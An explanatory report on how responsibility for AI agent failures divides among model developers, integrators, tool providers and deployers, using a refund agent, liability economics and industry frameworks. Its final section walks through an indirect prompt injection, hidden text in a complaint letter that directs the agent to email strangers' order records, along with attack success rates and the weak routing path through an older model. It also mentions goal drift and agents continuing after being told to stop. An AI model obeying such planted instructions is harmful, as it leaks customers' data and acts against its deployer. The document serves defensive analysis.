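# Which party in the AI supply chain is best placed to catch which agent failure

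## Who builds and runs an AI agent, and what can each party see and change?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, with limited human involvement. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its answer, whereas an agent can send the email, edit the file or move the money itself. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and run office routines such as scheduling. Several organisations are usually involved in an agent. One trains the model, another may adapt it, another builds it into a product, and another deploys it. If the agent deletes the wrong records or pays the wrong person, each organisation will have seen and controlled only part of what happened, so which of them could have caught the failure depends on what each could see and change.

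Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) came out of a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened from the country's legal community. The group identified the features that matter in deciding who is responsible: how far the system runs without human intervention, how freely it chooses its own steps, and what its tools let it do. The range of tools usually determines how much harm a malfunction can do.

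### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose a retailer buys a product from a software firm to handle refund requests on its website. The firm built the product on a commercial language model that a specialist company had trained further on customer-service conversations. The product uses a payment company's connector to move money. A shopper writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her £35 back.

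The model reads and writes text, and it acts only through other software that responds to what it writes. Every request to the model includes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The software firm writes most of them, and the retailer adds its own rules, such as a 30-day limit on returns. The tools here are an order lookup and the payment connector. A tool call is the model's request for outside software to perform an action, so a refund begins as a line of text with an order number and an amount. Memory carries notes from one step or conversation to the next, such as the fact that the shopper has already sent a photograph. Permissions set what the agent can do. It may read orders but not delete them, and it may refund up to £200 without approval. Larger refunds wait at an approval gate, where a person or a separate check must allow them. Logs record all this in several places.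 The software firm logs the run, the payment company logs the payment, and the model's host may log the text.

A single refund takes several exchanges between the software firm's program and the model. The program first sends the instructions, the shopper's message and a list of tools. The model reasons in writing, then issues a tool call for the order record. The program runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model issues a second call, for a £35 refund. The connector checks the credentials and pays. Every tool result therefore passes through the computers that run the model, whoever owns them. Permission limits can be set in ordinary code, such as a £200 refund ceiling in the connector, which holds whatever the model writes. The same ceiling in the standing instructions works only if the model follows it.

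### The parties

The foundation developer trains the general-purpose model on which the agent runs. A fine-tuner, here the customer-service specialist, trains an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. The integrator, here the software firm, builds the model into a product by adding instructions, tools, memory and safeguards. The payment company is a tool provider, which supplies a service or connector that an agent can call. The retailer is the deployer, which uses the agent in its own work and decides the agent's task, data and permissions. The shopper is the end user, who makes a request to the agent. Affected third parties, such as a small trader who sells kettles through the retailer's site and whose balance pays for each refund, take no part in the exchange but bear its consequences.

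Different texts use these terms differently. The EU AI Act uses "provider" of a system for the party this report calls the integrator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a firm that adapts the model and "user" for the business that uses it.

In an annex that it treated as a working document, not a final position, IMDA's working group split the chain more finely, into nine actors, and listed what each does and does not control. Model developers choose the architecture and training data, test for safety and build guardrails, but they do not control how others prompt, fine-tune and use the model. Tool providers control the tool's code, access checks and rate limits, but not when an agent calls it. System providers, the integrators of the refund example, design the workflow and its safeguards, but cannot control how far a deployer relies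 on the results or the quality of the deployer's data. Deployers set permissions and human oversight, but can do little about flaws in the system's design. End users control their requests and, where the workflow asks for them, their approvals. Affected third parties control no part of the supply chain and can only challenge a decision or seek a remedy.

The other three actors are the provider of the platform where builders assemble agents, the maker of the software that coordinates multi-step workflows, and whoever runs that software day to day. In the refund example, the integrator does all of that work.

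The annex has no row for fine-tuners and mentions fine-tuning only as something that model developers do not control. This is a gap, because a fine-tuner changes the behaviour of a model that it did not build. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fine-tuner can work without knowing how the developer built the original model, and that the developer need not know how others will fine-tune it or for what purpose.

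The table applies this to the refund agent, assuming a closed commercial model that runs on the foundation developer's own service.

| Party | Training data | Raw model reasoning | Prompts | Tool results | Business purpose | Final effects | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation developer | The base model's | Yes, for as long as it keeps the text | Yes, for as long as it keeps the text | Yes, as text that returns to the model | Only what the prompts reveal | No | The base model, its safety training and filters, access to the service |
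| Fine-tuner | Its own additions | No; summaries at most | Its own test prompts | Its own tests | In general terms | No | The added data and the behaviour it produces |
| Integrator | No | No; summaries at most | Yes | Yes | The product's purpose, less of each client's | In part, through logs | Instructions, choice of tools, memory, safeguards, logging |
| Tool provider | No | No | No | Its own tool's | Rarely | On its own system | The tool's functions, access checks, rate limits |
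| Deployer | No | No | Its own rules; conversations if the product shows them | If the product shows them | Yes | Yes, in its accounts and complaints | Task, data, permissions, approval gates, whether to use the agent at all |
| End user | No | No | Own messages | Only the agent's account of them | Own aim | Own refund | Own request |
| Affected third party | No | No | No | No | No | The harm to itself | Nothing inside the system |

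No row is complete, and Reed and colleagues reach the same view of AI supply chains in general. Knowledge of a risk may never reach the business that uses the system, they write, because a supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons or may not know that it has created the risk. Some risks also arise only when components are combined. For example, the payment connector might treat a blank amount as an order to refund everything, while the fine-tuned model leaves the amount blank whenever a shopper doesn't name a figure. The payment company and the fine-tuner might both find nothing wrong in their own tests. The integrator is the first party to have both components.

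### Who can read the model's reasoning

Before it answers or calls a tool, a current model usually writes out its reasoning, in which it restates the task, tries an approach and perhaps drops it. That text can be a good clue to why an agent did something odd, but the integrator does not see it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software firms that use its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a second model, but on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, it is off unless they ask for it. An integrator that instead tells the model to include its reasoning in its answer may get a refusal.

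OpenAI has much the same policy for its GPT models. It withholds the raw reasoning but offers an optional summary and an encrypted block that the customer's software can pass back so the model can continue where it stopped. Both companies charge for the hidden text. Google also offers summaries of the model's raw thoughts, as it explains in *Gemini thinking*.

So if the refund agent pays £135 instead of £35, the software firm can see the faulty tool call and perhaps a summary of the reasoning that led to it. Only the foundation developer could read the full reasoning, and only if it still had a copy. But IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning is another statistical output, not a direct trace of its decision, and may leave out steps that mattered.

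### What hosting changes

On the developer's own service, retention rules limit how far back the developer can look. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the default for most models is that Anthropic does not store prompts and outputs unless a feature needs it. An older Anthropic help article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, promised deletion within 30 days. Neither company's rules cover the payment connector, whose owner has its own.

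Customers with sensitive data can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for zero data retention, a contract under which the developer keeps none of the text after processing it. Automatic checks still run during processing, but nobody at the developer can later read a conversation in which an agent mishandled a refund. Even under such a contract, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child abuse material.

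Anthropic no longer routinely offers such contracts for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, whose prompts and outputs are kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each request on its own would miss it. Many regulated firms found the rule difficult to work with, and both developers have since moved towards a compromise.

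*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews OpenAI's version, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, including an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced its version in September 2026 and will release it in phases. It lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends flags to the customers' staff. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention.

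Under these schemes the developer still runs the detector, but the customer may be the only one who can read the conversation that triggered an alert. The customer will often be whoever holds the account with the developer. In the refund example that is the software firm, so the retailer might hear of an alert only if the software firm passed it on.

A cloud reseller adds another company to the chain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS generally shares no inputs or outputs with the developers, who cannot enter the accounts where their models run. The foundation developer then cannot see the prompts and tool results.

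The rule has not always held. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic now states that the retained data stays inside the cloud provider's environment. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, but for OpenAI's closed models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The cloud's name also doesn't reliably show who processes the data. AWS processes it on Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it on a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, and Google Cloud sells Claude under both arrangements.

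What each party can see and control changes most when a model's weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The foundation developer then sees no prompts, tool results or reasoning. Whoever runs the model can see all of these, including the raw reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text. IMDA's working group noted that a developer can cut off a customer who reaches the model through its service, but not one who has downloaded it. If the developer later finds a fault, it stays in each copy until the people running that copy replace or repair it.

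### When one firm holds several roles

A retailer with its own engineers may build the refund agent in-house. It is then both integrator and deployer, and has access to the logs and the customer complaints. A foundation developer that sells a finished agent is also its integrator. Anthropic, for instance, runs a managed agent service that keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, so it holds a run record that it might never have had if it had sold only the model. A role can also be split between companies. One may write the connector that agents call while another runs the underlying payment service, and an error in the amount could arise in either.

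### How the refund agent can fail

These differences affect which party is best placed to catch each of five kinds of failure. In prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads, such as a complaint letter that the shopper uploads, as an instruction. The model may also issue a destructive or unauthorised tool call, such as one that refunds a whole day's orders or deletes their records. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from its objective over a long run, for example from settling claims fairly to closing them fast. Fine-tuning may introduce a fault that the original model did not have, such as accepting any story about a lost parcel. Finally, a weakness in a model or connector that thousands of retailers share may cause the same wrong refunds at all of them, while each retailer sees only its own.

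## What makes one party better placed than another to catch a failure?

To catch a failure, a party needs information, control and incentive. Information means knowing that the failure is likely or under way, early enough to act. Control means being able to change something that makes the failure rarer, more visible or less harmful. Incentive means that the failure would cause the party enough lost money, lost customers or legal trouble to justify the effort of catching it. If one of these is missing, the others are usually of little use. For example, a small trader whose balance pays for wrong refunds can see the money go and badly wants it to stop, but can't change anything inside the system.

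Catching a failure also involves three jobs. Prevention means stopping the wrong action before it happens. Detection means noticing it, at the time or later. Containment means limiting the damage, for instance by stopping the agent, withdrawing its access or reversing what it did.

| | Information | Control | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Can the party foresee the failure? | Can it change the model, instructions, tools or permissions? | Does it gain if failures become rarer? |
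| Detect | Can it see the actions or effects that give the failure away? | Can it test, log and search the records? | Does it lose by not knowing? |
| Contain | Does it find out in time? | Can it halt the agent, cut off its access or undo its actions? | Does it bear the damage that continues? |

Suppose the refund agent pays £135 for a £35 kettle. The software firm was well placed to prevent this, because its program held the order record and could have compared the refund with the price before passing on the tool call. Its incentive to write that check depends on who pays for mistakes. The retailer is more likely to detect the error, in its accounts. The foundation developer's computers also handled both figures, but the developer can't tell a mistake from a £100 goodwill payment and has no particular reason to look. The retailer can contain the damage by withdrawing the agent's permission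 to pay, and the payment company may be able to hold back payments that have not yet gone through.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Often more than one party could catch a failure, and then cost matters. Economists and lawyers usually start from the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi thought the main purpose of accident law was to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Spending $1,000 to prevent $200 of harm raises that total, so the law shouldn't try to prevent every accident. It should hold responsible whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Posner, a judge who disagreed with much of the book, still thought this a useful starting point.

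Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if people could bargain freely in advance, they would arrange for the cheapest avoider to act, whatever the law said. Strangers who may collide on a road can't do that, so a court has to choose for them. The firms behind an AI agent fall between these two cases. The retailer has a contract with the software firm, which has one with the foundation developer, but the retailer and the developer may have none with each other.

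Even "best placed to avoid" can mean two things. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, credit the legal scholar Stephen Gilles with distinguishing the party best suited to weigh costs against benefits from the party best suited to act on the result. With agents, these can easily be different firms. A foundation developer may know better than anyone how often its model gets amounts wrong, while the software firm is the one that can cap refunds in ordinary code.

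More seriously, the idea fits only some accidents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, confines it to cases where either party could eliminate the risk alone. If the injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim by spending 20, only the injurer should act, because a second precaution would be wasted.

Most accidents are different, and Shavell gives an example. An accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if neither party takes care. Care by the victim costs 2 and lowers the chance to 12%. Care by the injurer costs 3 and lowers it to 10%. If both take care, it falls to 6%. The expected loss plus the cost of care is 15 if neither takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does, and 11 if both do. The injurer is the better choice if only one of them can act, but it is better still for both to take care. Shavell warns that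 looking for a least-cost avoider may mislead in such cases.

His model has one injurer and one victim, but with an AI agent, several firms may be in the injurer's position. The model still fits better than one might expect, because the deployer is often a victim that can also take precautions. The retailer loses the money and also sets the agent's permissions.

### An example with three safeguards

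The figures in this example are imaginary. A large American retailer uses the refund agent, and each year there is a 4% chance of a run of wrong refunds that costs $500,000. The expected loss, or the average over many such years, is $20,000 a year. The retailer's staff can review refunds in batches before paying them, which cuts the chance by 90% and costs $2,000 a year. The software firm can add code that compares each refund with the price on the order, which cuts the chance by 50% and costs $100 a year per customer. The foundation developer can train the model to handle amounts more carefully, which cuts the chance by 30% and costs $50 a year per customer.

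| Safeguards in place | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer's only | $50 | $14,000 | $14,050 |
| Integrator's only | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| Integrator's and developer's | $150 | $7,000 | $7,150 |
| Deployer's only | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Deployer's and integrator's | $2,100 | $1,000 | $3,100 |
| All three | $2,150 | $700 | $2,850 |

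If only one party could act, it should be the retailer. Its review costs $2,000 and saves $18,000, a net gain of $16,000, compared with $9,900 for the software firm's code and $5,950 for the developer's training. But the review is also the most expensive of the three safeguards, and the developer's training is the cheapest, both outright and per dollar saved. When each party can prevent a different share of the harm, "the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost" doesn't clearly identify one party.

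The software firm and the developer should still act after the retailer has. The retailer's review leaves an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The software firm's code halves that, saving $1,000 at a cost of $100. The developer's training then cuts the remaining $1,000 by 30%, saving $300 at a cost of $50. A rule that gave the whole job to the retailer would forgo a net saving of $1,150 a year for every customer like this one.

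The cost per customer is small only if the software firm has many customers. If the code costs the firm $100,000 a year and the firm has 1,000 customers, each customer's share is $100. With 50 customers, the share would be $2,000, and the code would no longer be worth adding to the retailer's review.

The arithmetic also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that the code still stops half of the bad runs that get past the staff. But if the runs the staff miss are those in which the order record itself shows the wrong price, the code and the model will miss them too, because they rely on the same record. The code and the training then save nothing once the review is in place, and the total with all three is $4,150, slightly worse than with the review alone. Multiplying the percentages would give a yearly chance of 0.14%, when the actual chance is 0.4%.

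Complete overlap is an extreme case, and a cheap safeguard can be worth its cost even if it overlaps a good deal with another. The software firm's code costs $100 and pays for itself if it stops just one in twenty of the bad runs that the staff miss. Its value depends on catching failures that the staff can't. Similarly, a second AI model that checks the first one's refunds is worth less if both come from the same developer and share a blind spot.

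One safeguard can also make the people who run another less careful. Shavell observes that drivers may watch less closely when cyclists are careful. If the retailer's staff relax because they trust the software firm's code, and stop 70% of bad runs instead of 90%, the total with all three safeguards rises to $4,250, which is more than alert staff would cost on their own.

### Why each party needs a reason to act

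The three firms may not all take their precautions, even though all three are worthwhile. Shavell finds that either of two reasons is enough to make a party careful. The party may be able to avoid the loss entirely by taking care, as a firm can under negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Or it may bear the loss itself and so gain by making it less likely. A party with neither reason gains nothing by spending money on safety. In Shavell's model, for example, a victim takes no care if the injurer always compensates them in full.

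This is the case for making every party that can reduce the risk bear some of the loss. But dividing the loss may not be enough. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that when several injurers act independently and each pays a fixed fraction of the loss, each takes too little care, because it pays the full cost of a precaution and gets back only part of the saving. In the refund example, with the other two safeguards in place, the retailer's review costs $2,000 and cuts the expected loss from $7,000 to $700, so it is worth doing. But if the retailer bore only 30% of any loss, it would save only $1,890 and would do better to skip the review.

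A counterargument, in favor of naming a single party, comes from Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's study of accidents that either of two parties could avoid alone, such as a collision between two barges or an injury from a product that the maker could make safer or the user could handle more carefully. If neither knows what care costs the other, neither can tell which of them a court will later call the least-cost avoider. Care by one also protects the other from liability, so each is tempted to leave it to the other, and both do too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". A fine for failing to take a required precaution avoids the problem, because the regulator can impose it whether or not an accident follows. They acknowledge that this result assumes an ideal regulator.

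The foundation developer and the retailer are in much the same position. The developer does not know whether the retailer reviews its refunds or what the review costs, and the retailer does not know how much effort the developer put into the model's handling of amounts. But unlike the crews of two barges, firms in a supply chain can ask each other and write the answers into a contract.

Exposure to a loss also does little to motivate a firm that can't pay for it. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes this as the judgment-proof problem, in which a party takes too little care when the harm it may cause exceeds its assets. A software firm with $50,000 in assets can lose no more from a $500,000 mistake than from a $50,000 one.

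### General presumptions about who is best placed

Working this out for every failure is laborious, and several writers offer a general answer instead. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that an agent's developer is generally best placed, as the maker of an ordinary product would be. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost of safety across their customers through the price. He adds that AI systems are so complex and opaque that others struggle to find or repair their defects. He makes an exception for users who understand the risk, such as a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and uses it anyway.

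Herbosch's argument is convincing for faults in the model itself. But he uses "developer" to mean whoever makes the agent or the system, which treats the foundation developer and the integrator as one party. In the refund example, one firm is responsible for the model's training and others are responsible for the £200 ceiling. His argument is also mainly about prevention. A foundation developer whose model runs on someone else's machines may see none of the agent's actions, in which case it can't detect a wrong refund or stop the next one. Being able to spread a cost through prices is also different from being able to avoid the harm. According to Posner, Calabresi himself treated distributing losses separately from reducing them.

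Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. The article opposes a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A registered securities firm has a compliance team and knows what it is using the model for, so it can probably avoid a violation more cheaply than the developer can. Solowey thinks this probably holds even for an amateur investor, because legal advice about one known activity costs less than a programme to guard against every violation any user might commit.

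Solowey's point about knowing the activity carries over well to agents. A retailer knows its own returns policy, and a foundation developer can't learn the policies of every shop. But he compares only the user and the AI provider. An integrator that sells a trading agent to 500 brokers also knows the activity, and can write one check for all of them. And while the compliance team knows the law and can see the firm's trades, it may not know that a model update has changed how the agent reads an ambiguous order.

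*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, proposes tying each company's duties to its role. It says developers and integrators know their own work on a model but usually not how others use it, so the deployer is generally best placed to judge whether a use fits the system's purpose, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. It compares this with privacy law, which gives different duties to the company that decides why to process personal data and the company that processes it on the first company's instructions.

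BSA's proposal comes closest to basing duties on each party's information and control, and it fits the refund agent, where some parties can see more than others. But BSA's members have a stake in how duties are assigned, because a duty that falls on deployers often falls on their customers. The proposal also treats what each company knows as fixed, though much of it depends on choices companies make. For example, the retailer can review the agent's conversations only if the software firm's product displays them. If duties covered only what a company could already see, a supplier could avoid some of its own by building a product that shows the supplier less.

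### Two industry schemes for dividing responsibility

Industry bodies have tried to turn such principles into detailed assignments. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes securing agents as a responsibility that model developers, deployers and users share, but this does not settle which of them should write the price check.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, wants responsibility divided more strictly. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the coalition approved in May, splits an AI system into five layers. The business layer covers the purpose, the policies and the rules of the industry, and in the refund example it belongs to the retailer. The information layer covers data and who may use it. The application layer is the product, with its tools and safeguards.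 The platform layer hosts and runs the model, and the last layer covers the model's development and training. CoSAI lists the components of each layer and says that each component should have exactly one accountable party, to prevent overlaps, though others may do some of the work or support it. For example, the firm that builds an application is accountable for its safety systems.

CoSAI complains that when an incident crosses several layers, the response stalls while each supplier blames another. This resembles the free-riding that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe, and naming an owner for each safeguard is a sensible remedy. It also conflicts less with Shavell's analysis than it first appears to, because CoSAI assigns owners to components, whereas Shavell is concerned with harms, and one harm can pass through many components. In CoSAI's example of a prompt injection that exposes personal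 data, four parties are each accountable for a different control.

The rule of one accountable party is harder to keep for fine-tuning and for highly autonomous agents. CoSAI makes the "model provider" accountable for fine-tuning, but it uses that term both for firms that train models from scratch and for firms that significantly modify them, so the foundation developer and the fine-tuner could each claim that the other is accountable. CoSAI also grades agents from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full autonomy). At levels 4 and 5, the application's developer and the agent platform's provider share accountability for the agent's behaviour.

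Under this grading, the deploying organisation is mainly accountable for what the agent does when a person starts every action. That accountability moves to the application's developer once the agent carries out whole plans. Oddly, a retailer that gives its agent more freedom would thus pass accountability to its supplier, although the retailer would still answer for the limits it had set.

CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to the law and to contracts. A software firm that is "accountable" for a missing price check loses nothing under the scheme itself, so the scheme defines the firm's job but provides neither of Shavell's reasons to do it.

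The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* in June 2026. The model gives one party, the Agent Owner, "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything an agent does. It builds on an earlier catalogue that divides 247 security objectives among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the provider of orchestrated services, the application provider and the customer. The new model adds the Agent Owner to these roles and maps the catalogue's assignments onto ten layers of an agent's architecture. Chains of accountability cover cases in which an agent hands part of its task to another agent.

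If an owner cannot pass on its accountability, an injured customer has someone to turn to, and nobody has to argue about which of five suppliers to blame. Solowey concedes that the bill he opposes has a similar advantage, since having a clearly liable party may lower the cost of running the legal system. But being accountable does not give the owner information or control. If the retailer is the Agent Owner, it is accountable for a fault in a fine-tuned model that it cannot inspect.

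Shavell's analysis suggests that if the retailer, as owner, also bore the whole loss, it would pay for its own review. The expected loss would stay at $2,000 unless the retailer could get the others to act. It could try to pay them to help, since $100 of code would save it $1,000. Shavell argues similarly that customers who know the risks of products perfectly pay less for dangerous ones, so makers have a reason to improve them even without liability. That pressure weakens when customers can't judge the risk, and a retailer that has never seen the software firm's test results can't tell whether the firm's product checks prices.

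## Who can stop instructions hidden in what an agent reads?

A prompt injection against the retailer's refund agent could arrive in a complaint letter. Suppose the agent accepts letters as attachments and can look up orders, send emails and pay refunds. A shopper uploads a letter about a broken kettle. The letter ends with a request, in white type that a person wouldn't notice, to email her the details of every other order delivered to the same postcode.

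The software firm's program converts the letter to plain text and adds it to the model's existing instructions and messages. If the attack works, the model issues a tool call to look up the orders in that postcode. Because the agent has permission to read orders, the program runs the call and returns the records. The model then issues a second call to email them. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and each tool has worked normally.

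The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the indirect form a few months later, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once a model can fetch web pages or emails, an attacker can plant text there and wait for somebody else's assistant to read it, without taking part in the conversation. One of their demonstrations used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot act against the person who had the page open.

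The indirect form also takes little effort to spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, that can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Why a model can't fully separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. A visitor could type a command into a web form's name field, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the program's own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats that text as a command.

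A language model has no such second channel. It receives one long sequence of text and uses all of it to predict what comes next. The software firm's program marks where the standing instructions end and where a tool result begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence. The model learns in training to give some parts more weight than others, but clever wording can sometimes overcome this tendency.

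Nobody could stop the letter from affecting what the model does, either, because the agent has to learn from it that the kettle arrived broken. Honest letters also contain requests, such as "please refund the card I paid with", which the agent should often follow. The model therefore has to judge which requests in a document fit its job, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

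### What the foundation developer can do

The foundation developer can train the model to judge better which instructions to follow. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the sources of text, with the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool results. They then trained a model on examples in which a lower source conflicted with a higher one, teaching it to continue the original task and ignore the planted request. Only someone who can change the model's weights can do this, which for a closed model mostly means the foundation developer. Every product built on the model benefits.

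The developer can also put classifiers around the model, which are separate automatic checks. Anthropic uses two kinds in its own agent products. One kind, which it calls probes, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. The other checks the model's tool calls and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now combines the two by default in a setting called auto mode. In the refund example, a probe might flag the white text in the letter. If it didn't, the second classifier might still block the email containing strangers' addresses.

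Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, vary enormously with the test.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% chance of a success | Not tested |
| The same | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not tested |
| Coding, older trained attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
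| Coding, stronger trained attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The safeguards in the browsing test were the full auto mode, and in the coding and computer tests they were the probes alone.

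The competition attacks come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Anthropic gives rivals' results only for this test. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant rival model, and at least one of 15 attempts against it succeeded 9.2% of the time. For most other rival models, the figure was between 24% and 53%. Claude ran without its injection safeguards, while the rivals ran as their makers offer them to the public, so the comparison does not obviously favour Anthropic. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it left out models that had been targets in the competitions because attacks written for a particular model make that model look worse.

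Claude Opus 5.5 came out later the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results similar to or better than those of its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

The gap between 0.1% and 57% for the same model comes mostly from differences between the attackers. The competition attacks are a fixed list, but for the coding tests Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, on the same 40 scenarios later used in the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because a real attacker seldom knows the target so well, but considers it a useful stress test.

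A low success rate for hidden-instruction attacks covers only the attacks tested, and it tends to go out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test had failed, with no safeguards on. By September, a stronger attacker was succeeding in 91% of its attempts on Opus 5, a newer model. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate in the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks to the benchmark, the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

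A safeguard that only the foundation developer controls can also expose an agent to injected instructions. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request as possibly dangerous hacking or biology, they can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The problem didn't appear in the Gray Swan benchmark, where the older model resisted attacks about as well as the new one. But a software firm that picks a model for its resistance to injection may, for some requests, be relying on a different model's resistance. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact, which no customer could do for it.

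The best results in the table also come from Anthropic's own products, where Anthropic is both foundation developer and integrator. A software firm that builds a refund agent on the bare model can't assume it gets the same probes and tool-call checks. Unless the firm adds equivalents, the column without safeguards better reflects its risk.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 200 attempts at 1% each, that is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At 0.1% each, it is about 18%.

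Real attempts are not independent, though. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth try. Instead, it was 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The table shows the same pattern. If all 40 coding scenarios had been equally vulnerable to the older attacker, with a 2.05% chance per attempt, it would have succeeded in nearly all of them within 200 attempts, but it succeeded in only 18.

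This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so the successes are concentrated in the easy ones. The formula then overstates the danger to an agent in a setting that is hard to attack and understates it in an easy one. The retailer can't learn from the foundation developer's average which kind of setting its agent is in, but the software firm could find out by attacking its own product with the retailer's real instructions and tools in place.

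Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect, though this is true only if someone tracks the attempts. A shopper who uploads 200 strange letters to one shop should stand out in that shop's logs, but one who sends a single letter to each of 200 shops will not. The software firm that serves all the shops could notice the repetition, and the foundation developer might too if it keeps the text.

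### What the integrator can do

The integrator can accept that a model will sometimes be fooled, and build the product so that a fooled model can't choose the next action. Willison sketched such a design in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The first model never sees that text.

The letter can no longer add a step to the plan, but it can still change a detail within a step, such as the address an email goes to. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, noticed this weakness and fixed it with a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

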